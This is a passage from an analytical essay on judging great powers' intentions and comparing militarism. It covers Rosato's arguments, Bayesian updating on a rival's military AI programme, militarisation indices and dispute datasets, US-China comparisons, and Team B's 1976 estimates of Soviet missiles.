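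### Can anyone know a great power's intentions?

Some scholars think no amount of care would solve the problem. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, Rosato (2014) argues that neither a state's domestic characteristics nor its behaviour reliably reveals its intentions. His later book gives three reasons. Outsiders cannot get first-hand information about a rival's intentions. Second-hand information, such as the rival's declarations and actions, is consistent with both peaceful and hostile aims. Finally, as Jervis also argued, intentions can change. In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a Belfer Center policy brief based on the 2014 article, Rosato concludes that great powers feel compelled to strengthen their forces and alliances, which can set off arms races, crises and possibly wars.

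Rosato's *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021) tests this on pairs of states that supposedly trusted each other, including Germany and Russia under Bismarck, Britain and the United States around 1900, and the superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He argues that all of them remained acutely uncertain about each other and competed for security as a result. Yarhi-Milo's evidence partly supports him on the last case, since Weinberger and the intelligence agencies stayed suspicious. Reagan's views are harder to reconcile with his argument, because Reagan said in Moscow in 1988 that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era. Both scholars may be right, since a government contains many observers and can keep hedging after its president has made up his mind.

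Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) responded to Rosato in *Correspondence*, and earlier work by several of them shows where they disagree with him. Glaser and Kydd had argued that costly acts can reveal motives. Mark Haas, another respondent, had found that most American leaders believed in Gorbachev's commitment to liberalism only after he proposed major democratic reforms of Soviet institutions. On this account, observers can learn something from a rival's domestic characteristics. But Haas's finding concerns what convinced the Americans, and Rosato could reply that they were convinced too easily.

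If a state's domestic characteristics cannot establish that it is peaceful, as Rosato argues, then a warlike tradition cannot establish that it is expansionist either. He still expects states to compete, because they cannot rule out that their rivals have hostile intentions.

His second reason, however, is not decisive, because evidence can be consistent with two explanations and still be much more probable under one of them. If B moves its mobile bridges to the river in winter, it may be holding an exercise, but its neighbour would be unwise to ignore the move. The neighbour can shift a few guns without being confident of B's intentions, but it needs to know how far each new piece of evidence should change its estimate of them.

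### How much should an AI programme change the estimate?

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The figures that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real country.

An analyst starts with a probability of 0.30 that a rival is expansionist and 0.70 that it is security-seeking, ignoring mixed cases. The analyst then learns that the rival is building military AI. An expansionist state would very probably do this, say with a probability of 0.95. But a security-seeking state would probably do it too, say with a probability of 0.85, for fear of falling behind.

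It helps to imagine 1,000 such rivals. Of the 300 expansionist ones, 285 build military AI, and so do 595 of the 700 security-seeking ones. That makes 880 builders, of which 285, or about 32 percent, are expansionist. The same calculation in symbols is:

P(expansionist | builds AI) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.85) ≈ 0.32

The news has moved the estimate from 0.30 to 0.32. It is weak evidence because it is only about 1.12 times as probable if the rival is expansionist as if it is not (0.95 divided by 0.85). A likelihood ratio of 1 would leave the estimate unchanged. On these figures, the analyst would learn more if the rival abstained. Only 15 of the expansionist states and 105 of the security-seeking ones would abstain, so the probability that an abstainer was expansionist would be one in eight.

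A second analyst starts with an estimate of 0.70 after studying the rival's wars, its officers' writings and perhaps some numerical measure of its militarism. The same AI programme raises this estimate to about 0.72. Starting from a cultural reading is legitimate if the reading is sound, but the analyst would mislead a minister by presenting the programme as the reason for alarm, because it barely changed the estimate.

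Now suppose the second analyst also thinks a country with such a history would be unlikely to build military AI for defence, and lowers the second probability from 0.85 to 0.40. The estimate rises to about 0.85. The analyst has counted culture twice, first in the starting probability and again in interpreting the evidence.

| What the analyst does | Starting probability that the rival is expansionist | Chance of the evidence if expansionist | Chance of the evidence if security-seeking | Revised probability |
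|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers the AI programme without a cultural reading | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Uses culture to set the starting probability | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Uses culture a second time to interpret the programme | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Finds evidence that separates the two kinds of state | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

This mistake is easy to make because the lower figure seems to reflect knowledge of the country. The second probability is the chance that this rival would build military AI if it wanted only security. A warlike past gives no obvious reason to lower it, since a state that has fought many wars may well expect another and arm for it. An analyst who lowers it has instead estimated how likely it is that this rival, already under suspicion, has an innocent motive.

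American intelligence agencies used similarly circular reasoning during the Cold War. Yarhi-Milo found that they used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet capabilities, then inferred Soviet intentions from those estimates, sometimes without noticing. In the 1980s, their overestimates of Soviet strategic forces contributed to overstated judgments of Soviet hostility.

The last row of the table describes better evidence. Suppose satellite photographs show B storing fuel and mobile bridges near the border, and 60 percent of expansionist states but only 20 percent of security-seeking ones would do this in B's position. The likelihood ratio is 3, which raises the estimate from 0.30 to about 0.56. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise it to about 0.79, but a second report based on the same photographs would add nothing.

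Under Bayes' rule, Brzezinski and Vance could both have revised their opinions correctly and still disagreed, because they started from different beliefs. Weinberger's position was more extreme, because he treated Gorbachev's concessions as no more likely to come from a reformed Soviet Union than from an aggressive one. No concession can change the mind of someone who gives every possible concession a likelihood ratio of 1 in this way.

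### Finding the culture that bears on a decision

To estimate how a security-seeking B would behave, an analyst has to know something about the people in B who would make the decision. Culture is legitimate evidence here, as long as the analyst uses it to work out what those people would do under each hypothesis. In *Cultural Topography* (2011), Jeannie Johnson and Matthew Berrett offer American intelligence analysts a seven-step method for finding the cultural facts that matter. Johnson had been a CIA analyst, and Berrett had managed intelligence analysts for a decade. Like Johnston, they distrust sweeping national profiles, and they add that even a single person draws on several cultures.

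The analyst first chooses a narrow issue. For the third state, this might be whether B will use its targeting system to support an attack within two years. Next, the analyst lists everyone who could affect the outcome and selects one group, perhaps the planning department of B's general staff. If the analyst later finds that the artillery school matters more, the analyst starts again with the school. The analyst then lists all the influences on the group's members. B's planners might share a home region, a religion, engineering degrees and service in the war for the province.

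The fourth step takes the longest. The analyst gathers information under four headings:

- **Identity** covers the traits that a group sees in itself and the reputation it seeks. B's planners may think of themselves as guardians of the border or as the men who will recover lost lands.
- **Norms** are the accepted and expected ways of behaving, such as whether an officer may let software choose a target without asking a superior.
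- **Values** are the things that bring honour or status. The analyst would want to know if B promotes officers for boldness or for keeping casualties low.
- **Perceptual lens** means the filter through which a group decides what is true about others, including whether B's planners believe that their neighbour is preparing to attack.

Johnson and Berrett suggest looking for evidence of a country's strategic culture in school textbooks, military orders, memoirs, television dramas and jokes. They also recommend comparing a government's past speeches with what it then did, to learn how well its speeches predict its actions. One researcher tracked rumours in Iraqi newspapers during the American occupation and found that many Iraqis believed the United States was behind the insurgency, reasoning that a superpower could have stopped it if it had wanted to. An American analyst who relied only on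 their own sense of what was plausible would probably not have guessed this.

In the fifth step, the analyst discards most of what he has found. He keeps only the factors that are relevant to the issue, well established and widely shared within the group, and likely to make its members cooperate or resist when outsiders deal with them. In B, he might keep a fear of surprise attack but would drop the planners' fondness for cavalry songs. In the sixth step, he traces each remaining factor to its source to see whether one tradition dominates or several pull the group in different directions. Finally, he writes a paper for policymakers on where they might find cooperation and what would provoke resistance.

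The third state could use the result to improve its estimates. If it learned that B's planners dread a surprise attack, it would have reason to expect them to keep fuel and bridges near the border even if they did not want to invade. The example's 0.20 probability would then be too low, and the photographs would be less alarming.

Johnson and Berrett illustrate the value of cultural analysis with NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999. American planners expected the campaign to last three days, but it lasted almost eighty. Serbian children learn about Prince Lazar, who in 1389 chose to die fighting the Ottomans rather than surrender. Johnson, who was on a team of analysts covering Serbia, recalls that most of them knew the story but had no systematic way to judge how much it mattered. The legend is a plausible explanation for Serbia's resistance, but Johnson and Berrett offer it in hindsight. Serbia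 did eventually give in, and a government with no such legend might also have held out in the hope that NATO would lose patience. The example also concerns how long a state will resist an attack, rather than whether it plans to launch one.

By 2011 analysts had written only a handful of papers with the method. Johnson and Berrett report that a participant in one policy review thought the analysts knew as much about the country as anyone in the room, and that a special envoy picked one of the papers from a large pile to keep. These reactions are encouraging, but they do not show that forecasts improved. Johnson notes in *Strategic Culture Scholarship* that two volumes in 2018 presented the method as a research approach, one to states' decisions about nuclear weapons and the other to military culture. Both subjects are closer to military AI than some of the actors the 2011 article suggests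 studying, such as village councils and dissident groups.

The method is also slow. Analysts who must produce reports every day have little time to read another country's schoolbooks, and some offices have given them short sabbaticals to do so. The method would be harder still to apply to B, because the small group of officers who decide what the targeting system is for don't give interviews. The analyst would have to piece together their outlook from what they have published and from people who have met them.

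## How can the militarism of different countries be compared?

Studying a single group of B's officers can take months, so a government with several possible enemies will often want something quicker, such as a number it can look up for every country. Research institutes and political scientists publish many such numbers. Most describe militarization, the measurable weight of the armed forces in a country's resources, politics and society. Readers tend to take them as measures of militarism, the readiness of a state or society to value and use military force, and can then easily treat them as evidence of a country's plans.

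Researchers have compared countries by the resources they give their armed forces, the place of soldiers in politics and society, how often they have used force, and what their people think about war. The United States, China and Russia rank in a different order depending on the measure, so anyone who quotes a ranking should know which measures it uses.

### Money, soldiers and heavy weapons

The Bonn International Centre for Conflict Studies (bicc), a German research institute, has published the Global Militarisation Index since 2003. In the current edition, *Global Militarisation Index 2025*, von Boemcken, Baripoglu and colleagues (2025) rank 151 countries by the weight of the military relative to society as a whole. They combine six indicators and admit that their decision about how much each one counts is subjective.

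| What the index compares | Weight |
|---|---|
| Military spending as a percentage of GDP | 5 |
| Military spending in relation to health spending | 3 |
| Military and paramilitary personnel in relation to population | 4 |
| Military reserves in relation to population | 2 |
| Military and paramilitary personnel in relation to physicians | 2 |
| Heavy weapons in relation to population | 4 |

The arithmetic is easiest to follow for one country. Von Boemcken, Mutschler and colleagues (2023), in *Global Militarisation Index Codebook*, use Germany, which by their figures spent 1.39 percent of its GDP on the military in 2022. They add one to this figure, so that a country that spends nothing gets zero, and take the base-10 logarithm, which is about 0.38. The logarithm keeps a few extreme countries from making all the others look alike. They then convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1 with the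 formula

x = (y − min) / (max − min)

Here y is Germany's logarithm, while min and max are the lowest and highest logarithms for any country in any year, 0 and 2.07. This gives Germany a score of about 0.18. The same method applies to the other five indicators. For example, Germany's 3,600 heavy weapons equal 4.3 per 100,000 inhabitants, which gives a score of 0.28.

Next they multiply each result by its weight, add up the six products and divide by 20, the sum of the weights. Germany's average is 0.117. Finally, they normalise the averages too and multiply by 500, so that scores run from 0 to 500. Germany scored about 85, but would have scored 59 without this last normalisation. No country comes close to the maximum on all six indicators, so this step spreads the countries' averages across the full scale.

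In the 2025 edition Ukraine comes first with a score of 338 and Israel second with 275. Russia is fifth with 213. The United States is only 29th, although it spent $997 billion on defence in 2024, which was 37 percent of the world's military spending. China has more military personnel than any other country, but the tables place it 97th. (One passage in the report says 98th, which is Belgium's place in the tables.)

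Russia ranks far above the United States and China mainly because its armed forces are large for its much smaller economy and population. Von Boemcken and colleagues estimate that military spending in 2024 probably exceeded 7 percent of GDP in Russia. It was 3.4 percent in the United States and probably under 2 percent in China. The logarithm narrows these gaps. At 7 percent, Russia's spending share is twice the American one, but its score on this indicator is only about 1.4 times as high. At 2 percent, China's score would be about three-quarters of the American one. Spending accounts for roughly half of Russia's total score and personnel for only a seventh.

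Population matters because three of the indicators are measured per person. China has about ten times as many people as Russia, so it would need ten times as many tanks and guns to get the same score for heavy weapons. A Russian general comparing the two armies across their shared border would care about the total number of tanks rather than the number per person.

The United States also ranks lower because it spends so much on health, most recently 16.5 percent of GDP. If it halved that spending and left its armed forces unchanged, its score for military spending relative to health spending would rise by more than 80 percent, even though other countries would have no new reason to fear it.

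Small differences in rank mean very little. Russia in fifth place and Azerbaijan in tenth are less than five points apart on the 500-point scale, so slightly different weights could reorder them. According to the codebook, spending figures for autocratic states are often rough estimates. The index omits North Korea, probably the most militarized country in the world, because the country keeps its figures secret. Critics object that bicc does not adjust spending for purchasing power, even though the same sum pays for more soldiers where wages are low. This is a serious problem when comparing the American and Chinese defence budgets in dollars, but less of one for a ratio of two sums a country spends in its own currency.

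The Global Militarisation Index captures very little of military AI. Since 2022 it has counted medium and heavy combat drones, military satellites and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area and then crash into a target. It does not count software or light drones, which both sides in Ukraine use in enormous numbers. *Global Militarisation Index* (Bayer, Alberth et al., 2021) explains why the index could not include even cyber capabilities, which governments have been building for much longer than military AI. A count of official cyber units, doctrines and exercises would probably find only a fraction of what a state can do. A count of known attacks would miss every capability that a state has not yet used, and it would depend on identifying the attackers. It would also exaggerate the share of attacks on English-speaking countries, because researchers find reports of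 those attacks more easily.

The same difficulties apply to AI. When states A and B buy their targeting system, only its price affects their scores. If the software let each of B's guns hit three times as many targets, B's score would not reflect the improvement, because B would still have the same number of guns.

The index also cannot show why a state is militarized. Ukraine ranks first because Russia invaded it, and Ukraine's military spending had reached 34 percent of GDP by 2024. Finland, Estonia, Lithuania and Poland are all in the top 26, and von Boemcken and colleagues say these countries are building up their forces to deter a Russian attack. An analyst who took the ranking as a list of likely aggressors would wrongly conclude that Ukraine threatened Russia more than Russia threatened it. The index's compilers describe it as non-normative and say that the high scores of Ukraine,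 Israel and Armenia are understandable given the threats these countries face, but they think that high militarization tends to worsen a security dilemma.

A falling score also does not mean that a state will use less force. The United States' score on the index fell very slightly in the most recent period because its economy grew faster than its defence budget. The same report mentions that the United States and Israel have since carried out joint strikes on Iran.

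### Soldiers in politics and society

Money and weapons are only part of what people mean by militarism. An army's size doesn't determine its influence over politics, and even a small army may run the government. Bayer and colleagues therefore proposed measuring three dimensions of militarization separately. They would keep the existing index for material resources, use a second dataset for the army's influence over politics, and create a third for its relations with society. Researchers would ask whether the government may deploy soldiers at home, whether the army represses the regime's opponents, and whether conscription brings large numbers of civilians into contact with military life.

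The Multidimensional Measures of Militarization (M3) dataset has 30 indicators across material, political and social dimensions and covers 1990 to 2020. Its compilers say that military capacity does not simply lead to aggressive policy. The data predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and most of the military AI that now worries governments.

Separate dimensions keep apart things that a single score would mix. The United States spends heavily and fights often, but elected civilians command its forces, and it has relied on volunteers since 1973. In China, the PLA is formally the armed force of the Communist Party, and Xi Jinping commands it as chairman of the party's Central Military Commission. The PLA's political role is large in that it exists partly to keep the party in power, but small in that generals who defy the party lose their posts. Russia drafts young men every year and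 has brought military training back into its schools since 2022. It would be hard to say which of the three is the most militaristic without first deciding how to weigh, for example, military training in schools against military hardware.

An army's political role is also a poor guide to a country's foreign policy. Myanmar's military has been fighting a civil war against its own population since 2021, and the country has risen from 45th to 19th on bicc's index. Its neighbours have to deal with refugees and smuggling but have little reason to expect an invasion, because the army is busy at home. Botswana is the most militarized country in sub-Saharan Africa and gives its armed forces a prominent place in society, but it is also among the region's most stable and secure countries.

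Social militarization may be more relevant to whether a country can sustain a long war than to whether it will start one. A country whose citizens have served in the army and respect it can probably replace its losses more easily, which a rival's planners would want to know. But Finland has kept conscription for decades because it fears Russia, and a third state could not tell from conscription alone whether Finland was preparing to defend itself or to attack.

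### Counting disputes and wars

A state's record of using force seems to be better evidence of militarism than its budget, because it shows what the state has done. The best-known data come from the Correlates of War project, which American political scientists founded in the 1960s. Jones, Bremer and Singer (1996) define a militarized interstate dispute as a case in which one state explicitly directs a threat, display or use of military force short of war at another state's government, representatives, forces, property or territory. They found more than 2,000 such disputes between 1816 and 1992.

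If B's navy sends ships to frighten its neighbour and nobody fires, that can count as one dispute, and so can a month of shelling. To tell them apart, researchers record how hostile each dispute became, on a scale from 1 for no military response to 5 for war, with threats, displays and uses of force in between.

In *China's Militarized Interstate Dispute Behaviour 1949–1992* (1998), Johnston, who had earlier studied the Ming dynasty, used these data to compare Communist China with other major powers and ranked it the second most dispute-prone. He also found that China's disputes were significantly more hostile than average, and America's significantly less. He checked this with a finer scale and got the same result. The scale multiplied the level of hostility by a code for the type of action, so that a threat to blockade scored 4 and the most extreme form of war scored 105.

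The average partly reflects what each state was able to do, which makes the American result less surprising. A state with a large navy and bases around the world can threaten many countries at little risk, and every threat that ends without shooting lowers its average. China had no such navy in these years, and several of its quarrels were with neighbours that had armies on its border.

Johnston warned readers not to infer a state's intentions from its place in his ranking, because the count of disputes includes those that the other side started. He specifically rejected the claim that China was the second most aggressive major power.

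Johnston's figure for China's disputes in the early 1990s is probably too low, perhaps because he divided by the whole decade. He gives an average of 0.3 a year, the lowest of the major powers, against 2.6 for the United States and 2 for France. The same note says that China had three disputes in that period, and three disputes in three or four years would average between 0.75 and 1 a year. China would still be well below the United States, but Johnston himself thought there were too few cases to show a trend.

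Johnston also tested whether militarization goes together with disputes. The Correlates of War project measures national power with six components, including steel production and population, and he calculated the shares of China's total that came from military spending and military personnel. The spending share accounted for about 24 percent of the variation in China's dispute behaviour, and the personnel share for about 8 percent. He found no statistically significant relationship for the United States, so militarization may be a useful indicator for some countries but not others. Even for China, the direction of causation is uncertain, because a government that expects a fight will spend more on its army beforehand.

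These results depend on how accurately the disputes were coded. In 1998 Johnston assumed that any errors were random and would cancel out. Gibler, Miller and Little later checked the data dispute by dispute. In *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, they proposed changes to more than 72 percent of the original data and recommended removing 373 disputes, almost 15 percent of the total. Some of these contained no military incident that met the project's rules, and others were parts of the same dispute. They reported source problems for 19. After more than nine years of correspondence with the project, Gibler and Miller (2023) published a replacement, *Militarized Interstate Confrontations (MIC) Dataset*, which covers 1816 to 2014. Correlates of War's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* remains available. Anyone who quotes a number of disputes for China or the United States should therefore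 say which dataset and version it comes from.

Further checking will not settle some disagreements, because coders have to decide whether force was "explicitly directed" at another state, which requires a judgment about purpose. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, an event that *China's foreign policy crises after the Cold War* lists among the major crises between the two countries. The US government called the bombing an accident, but many Chinese people did not believe this. Data meant to help judge intentions can therefore depend on someone's earlier judgment of intention.

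Scholars who study China more closely have counted fewer and larger events. Fravel (2008), in *Power Shifts and Escalation*, counted twenty-three territorial disputes since 1949 and found that China had used force in six and offered concessions in seventeen. These groups can overlap because a state can fight over a border and later negotiate. Whiting, in *China's Use of Force, 1950-96, and Taiwan*, examined eight military engagements that involved the United States, the Soviet Union or their proxies. These include the Korean War, which falls outside Fravel's subject because it was not mainly a territorial dispute between China and a neighbour. Fravel's six disputes involving force, Whiting's eight engagements and Johnston's much longer list of disputes differ in number because the three scholars counted different things.

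The Military Intervention Project has compiled US interventions since 1776. It is a valuable source on American behaviour, but it covers only one country. Comparing its total with Fravel's six would be meaningless, because the total covers two and a half centuries of interventions of many sizes, while Fravel's count covers six decades of fights over land.

Russia's recent wars show why the type of force a state uses matters as much as how often it uses force. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and declared four more Ukrainian provinces part of its territory in 2022. Fravel considers a state's handling of its territorial disputes a key indicator of whether it wants to change the existing order. By that standard, one annexation is stronger evidence of expansionist aims than a dozen naval patrols, although a simple count of disputes would give the patrols twelve times the weight.

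### Asking people about war

Beliefs are a more direct measure of militarism than military budgets or battles. The World Values Survey, which interviews people in dozens of countries, has long asked whether they would be willing to fight for their country. A yes doesn't necessarily indicate militarism, because people can give that answer for opposite reasons. In 2022, a Ukrainian and a Russian might both have said yes, one to defend Kyiv and the other to help capture it.

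A better survey would ask about particular uses of force, such as defending an ally, recovering a lost province or striking first at a rival that seems to be preparing an attack. Even then, a ranking of the three publics would be hard to trust. Russia has made it a crime to "discredit" its armed forces, so a Russian who opposes the war has good reason to lie to a pollster. Chinese respondents may also give the answers they think officials want. Americans can speak more freely, but their answers change when a war goes badly.

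People may also see their own country as peaceful and still support its wars. According to Johnston, most open Chinese writing on strategy in the 1990s claimed that the Chinese are a uniquely peace-loving people, that the People's Republic had never occupied an inch of another state's territory, and that it had invaded others only to "teach" them "a lesson" after they attacked first. A person who believes all this will tell a pollster that China should never commit aggression, but if a war begins, will probably accept the government's account of it as a counterattack. Americans who see their country as a defender of freedom can reason the same way about an American invasion.

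Leaders' attitudes matter more than the public's, but researchers can rarely survey leaders. Interviews with officials and advisers are the nearest substitute. Johnston interviewed foreign-policy analysts in Beijing and Shanghai in the first half of 1996, soon after China had held military exercises and fired missiles in the Taiwan Strait. The official position was that the muted reaction of other Asian states showed they agreed with China about Taiwan. Privately, many analysts thought the exercises had achieved nothing except to make China's future threats more credible. The exercises had also won votes for Lee Teng-hui, the Taiwanese president whom Beijing wanted to weaken. A survey that recorded only official answers would have missed this disagreement.

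More worryingly, one senior PLA strategist concluded that China's top leaders probably did not understand the security dilemma well, and so were less sensitive to how other states might react to their military modernization. Johnston added that the same was true of American and Soviet leaders for most of the Cold War, and he criticised the Clinton administration for pursuing missile defences without considering that China might build more nuclear weapons in response. A few conversations in 1996 cannot establish what Xi's circle believes today, but they suggest that interviewers could learn more by asking officials how they think other countries see China's new weapons than by asking whether they favour peace.

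### Do fewer wars show more peaceful aims?

In debates about which country should lead in AI, people sometimes argue that the world has less to fear from powerful AI in Chinese hands than in American ones. They say that China has not fought a large war since 1979, while the United States has since fought in Iraq, Afghanistan and several other distant countries.

The argument's facts are broadly right, and it is a useful correction for Americans who think of their own forces as purely defensive. Part of the Chinese record does suggest restraint. Fravel found that China had rarely used its military superiority to seize land or to bargain hard for it, and had taken little territory that it did not control before the fighting began. He also found that China had not become more aggressive in its territorial disputes as its power grew after 1990. Weakness cannot explain all of this, because China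 was much stronger than many of the neighbours to which it made concessions.

However, the argument depends heavily on its starting date. The years before 1980 include the Korean War, the wars with India and Vietnam, the clashes with the Soviet Union, and two crises over islands held by Taiwan. In Johnston's count, which begins in 1949, China ranks second among the major powers. One can fairly prefer the later period because Mao is dead and China has changed, but if a country's behaviour can change that much in one generation, its peaceful decades are also a poor guide to how the next generation will behave.

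The opportunity to fight distant wars has also changed. For most of the period since 1979, China could not have sent a large force to the Middle East even if its leaders had wanted to, while the United States had aircraft carriers, overseas bases and, after 1991, no rival able to stop it. A state that cannot fight far from home will have few distant wars whatever its aims, so the absence of such wars is weak evidence about those aims. The evidence should become more informative as China's navy and network of bases grow, because its leaders will then be able to choose whether to fight such wars.

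Alliances also give the United States more occasions to use force than China has. The United States has promised to defend dozens of countries in Europe and Asia, and each promise can draw it into another country's conflict. China has a defence treaty only with North Korea. Some American uses of force were therefore responses to an ally's request, as when the United States led the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 at the request of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. But alliances account for only some American uses of force. No treaty obliged the United States to invade Iraq in 2003, and several of its closest allies opposed the invasion.

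Geography, by contrast, makes the comparison less favourable to the United States. Vasquez and Henehan (2001), in *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992*, found that disputes over territory are generally more likely to lead to war than other kinds. The People's Republic began with many neighbours and unsettled borders, so one would expect it to have fought more than a country with two friendly neighbours and an ocean on either side. The political scientist Steve Chan notes that China has since settled most of its land borders, but its maritime boundaries remain contentious. The United States had no comparable border problems in these decades. Most of its wars were far away, and its leaders had more freedom to stay out of them.

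The remaining Chinese disputes are also the ones where Fravel's findings are least reassuring. He argues that a state's bargaining power in a territorial dispute depends on how much of the land it already holds and how well its forces can fight over the rest. China has usually used force when an opponent was gaining in either respect, especially where China held little or none of the land. It holds none of Taiwan, where it started major crises in September 1954, August 1958 and July 1995, although it wanted the island just as much in the years between.

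Fravel's argument implies that growing military power could make China calmer about Taiwan, because its leaders would expect their position to improve with time. A move by Taiwan towards formal independence, or a much closer American military commitment to the island, could have the opposite effect. The argument is almost two decades old, and a war could begin for other reasons. Still, it is more useful for a government to watch how China's leaders judge their prospects over Taiwan than to count the years since China's last war.

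A count of wars also leaves out most of what China now does at sea. Its aircraft and warships regularly operate close to Taiwan, and its forces have practised blockading the island. Its coast guard has rammed Philippine vessels and fired water cannon at them in disputed waters. Military exercises meant to frighten Taiwan are coercion, even though none of these actions is war. Von Boemcken and colleagues report that Brunei, whose claims in the South China Sea partly conflict with China's, has substantially increased its military spending since 2022 because of growing tensions there. A state that can get what it wants by threats and pressure will look peaceful in a count of wars, but its neighbours may still be right to fear it.

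Beijing regards all this as defending its own territory, but Taiwan and the Philippines are concerned with whether China will use force to get what it claims.

The United States has used force often, and since the end of the Cold War it has mostly done so against much weaker opponents. Its wars in Iraq and Afghanistan suggest that its leaders will use force when they expect to win easily, including to remove a government they consider dangerous. It annexed neither country, so these wars are poor evidence that it wants other countries' land. Iranian planners would still have reason to worry, because the United States could attack to remove their government even though it does not want Iranian territory.

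American motives are also hard to sort into fear and ambition. The Bush administration defended the invasion of Iraq as a way to remove a threat before it grew. Many officials sincerely believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which turned out to be false, and some also hoped to change the politics of the whole Middle East. The invasion could therefore be attributed to either fear or ambition, and counting the wars a country has fought would not show which.

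The United States fights so often that its record gives some reason to expect it to use new military AI in combat fairly soon. China's record gives less reason to expect this. But a state that uses such software early is not necessarily expansionist, and one that has not yet used it may be saving it for a single war that matters more than all the others. The number of past wars alone should therefore change an analyst's estimate of either country's aims only slightly.

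A sounder comparison would include the occasions when each state could have used force but did not. Johnston criticized an earlier book by Gerald Segal, which examined nine cases of Chinese force between 1949 and 1985, for looking only at crises in which China had fought. This made it hard, he argued, to learn why China had fought in those cases and not in others. Fravel avoids this problem by starting from all twenty-three territorial disputes and examining which of them turned violent. No one has an equally clear list for the United States. It has forces on every continent and could have intervened in almost any crisis of the past thirty years, so researchers would first have to agree on which ones to count.

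## How well have cultural readings of rivals' weapons programmes held up?

Historians can now check some old judgments about a rival's aims, because archives have opened and retired officials have talked. American experts made such a judgment about the Soviet missile force in 1976, the KGB about NATO in the early 1980s, Soviet officials about American germ warfare in the 1970s, and several European governments about the Russian army in the winter of 2021–22. All of them could see part of what the rival was doing but not why, so they inferred its aims from beliefs about its history, its character, or how any sensible government behaves.

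### Team B and the Soviet missile force, 1976

By the mid-1970s American intelligence knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had. In 1974 Soviet forces began deploying intercontinental missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a separate target, and they were soon adding about 500 warheads a year. American analysts could also see civilian shelters, hundreds of hardened command posts and a new bomber, which NATO called Backfire.

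US intelligence agencies had misjudged the Soviet missile force before. In 1964, according to former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, they expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. The agencies assumed in those years that Soviet leaders wanted a satisfactory deterrent and would more or less stop once they had one.

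In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outside experts interpret the same intelligence as the agencies' analysts. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on Soviet aims, now usually called Team B. By the panel's own account, the organisers had deliberately picked members who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The panel had at most twelve weeks to do its work.

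Team B's report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), accused the intelligence agencies of mirror-imaging, much as Snyder did a year later. The panel argued that Americans, living in a commercial democracy that had long been safe from attack, imagined Soviet leaders who disliked war and wanted to spend less on weapons. Team B looked instead to Russian history. It denied that Russia had suffered an exceptional number of invasions, and wrote that Russia had "probably done more invading itself" and that no other country had grown so fast or held on to its conquests so tenaciously. Under Soviet doctrine, the panel added, leaders were to be careful when the overall balance of power was against them and to press forward when it turned in their favour.

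A careful reader could have found two weaknesses in this argument at the time. Team B attributed Soviet caution to military inferiority, so decades of caution could not count against its theory. It also inferred what the Soviet government wanted from how Soviet officers expected to fight. But it attributed the offensive character of Soviet thinking partly to the German surprise attack of 1941 and to the leaders' doubts that their own people would stay loyal in a long defensive war. Both are reasons for fear, and a frightened government could have adopted the same doctrine.

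Team B concluded that Soviet leaders sought global hegemony and military superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It thought the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

Later evidence is strongest on the accuracy of Soviet missiles. This bears on the conclusion because only very accurate missiles can destroy an enemy's missiles in their silos. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checked the American estimates against Soviet records, including the papers of a former official, Vitalii Kataev. Analysts measure accuracy by the radius of the circle within which half of the warheads land. For the first Soviet missiles with separately aimed warheads, the agencies had estimated about 470 metres, and they generally assumed about 400 after the outside experts challenged them. The radius in the Soviet records is 650 to 700 metres. For the improved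 models that entered service from 1979, the agencies estimated 220 to 280 metres, while the Soviet figures are about 350 to 430.

An illustration shows why such differences matter. Suppose a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 300 metres, and misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern. If r is the accuracy radius in metres, the chance that one warhead succeeds is

1 − 0.5^((300/r)²)

Two warheads aimed at the same silo have an 86 percent chance of destroying it if r is 250 metres and a 54 percent chance if r is 400 metres.

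Americans who discussed the nuclear balance in the late 1970s often assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of US land-based missiles. In 1981 US intelligence agencies calculated that a Soviet attack with two warheads per silo would already destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman force. According to Podvig, the Soviet force barely reached that capability in 1991.

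Podvig also found evidence of what Soviet missiles were for. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Soviet politicians, officers and missile designers argued so fiercely over nuclear strategy that the dispute became known as the "small civil war". They chose to build missiles that could survive an attack and retaliate, rather than keep vulnerable ones that would have been useful mainly in a first strike. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* supports this account. According to the interviews, a 1968 Defence Ministry study found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first, and virtually all the officials said they had thought the United States was preparing a first strike. Retired officers have an interest in sounding defensive, but the technical records support what they said.

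The Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *The Soviet Missile Threat* (2008) quotes a passage in which Podvig attributes the build-up mainly to the inertia of the Soviet military industry and the lack of any mechanism to restrain it. He does not call the build-up benign. Team B had treated the missiles, shelters and bombers as parts of one design, and had criticised the agencies for examining each separately.

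Team B's other forecasts also did badly. It thought the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the real number. It knew that Soviet researchers were working on new ways to detect submarines, and it found the lack of a finished system so puzzling that it suggested some might already be in service, though none has come to light. It also expected growing strength to make Soviet leaders bolder. They did invade Afghanistan in December 1979, but Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, cites Mark Kramer's finding that Politburo transcripts from as early as 1980 were full of worry about the country's relative power.

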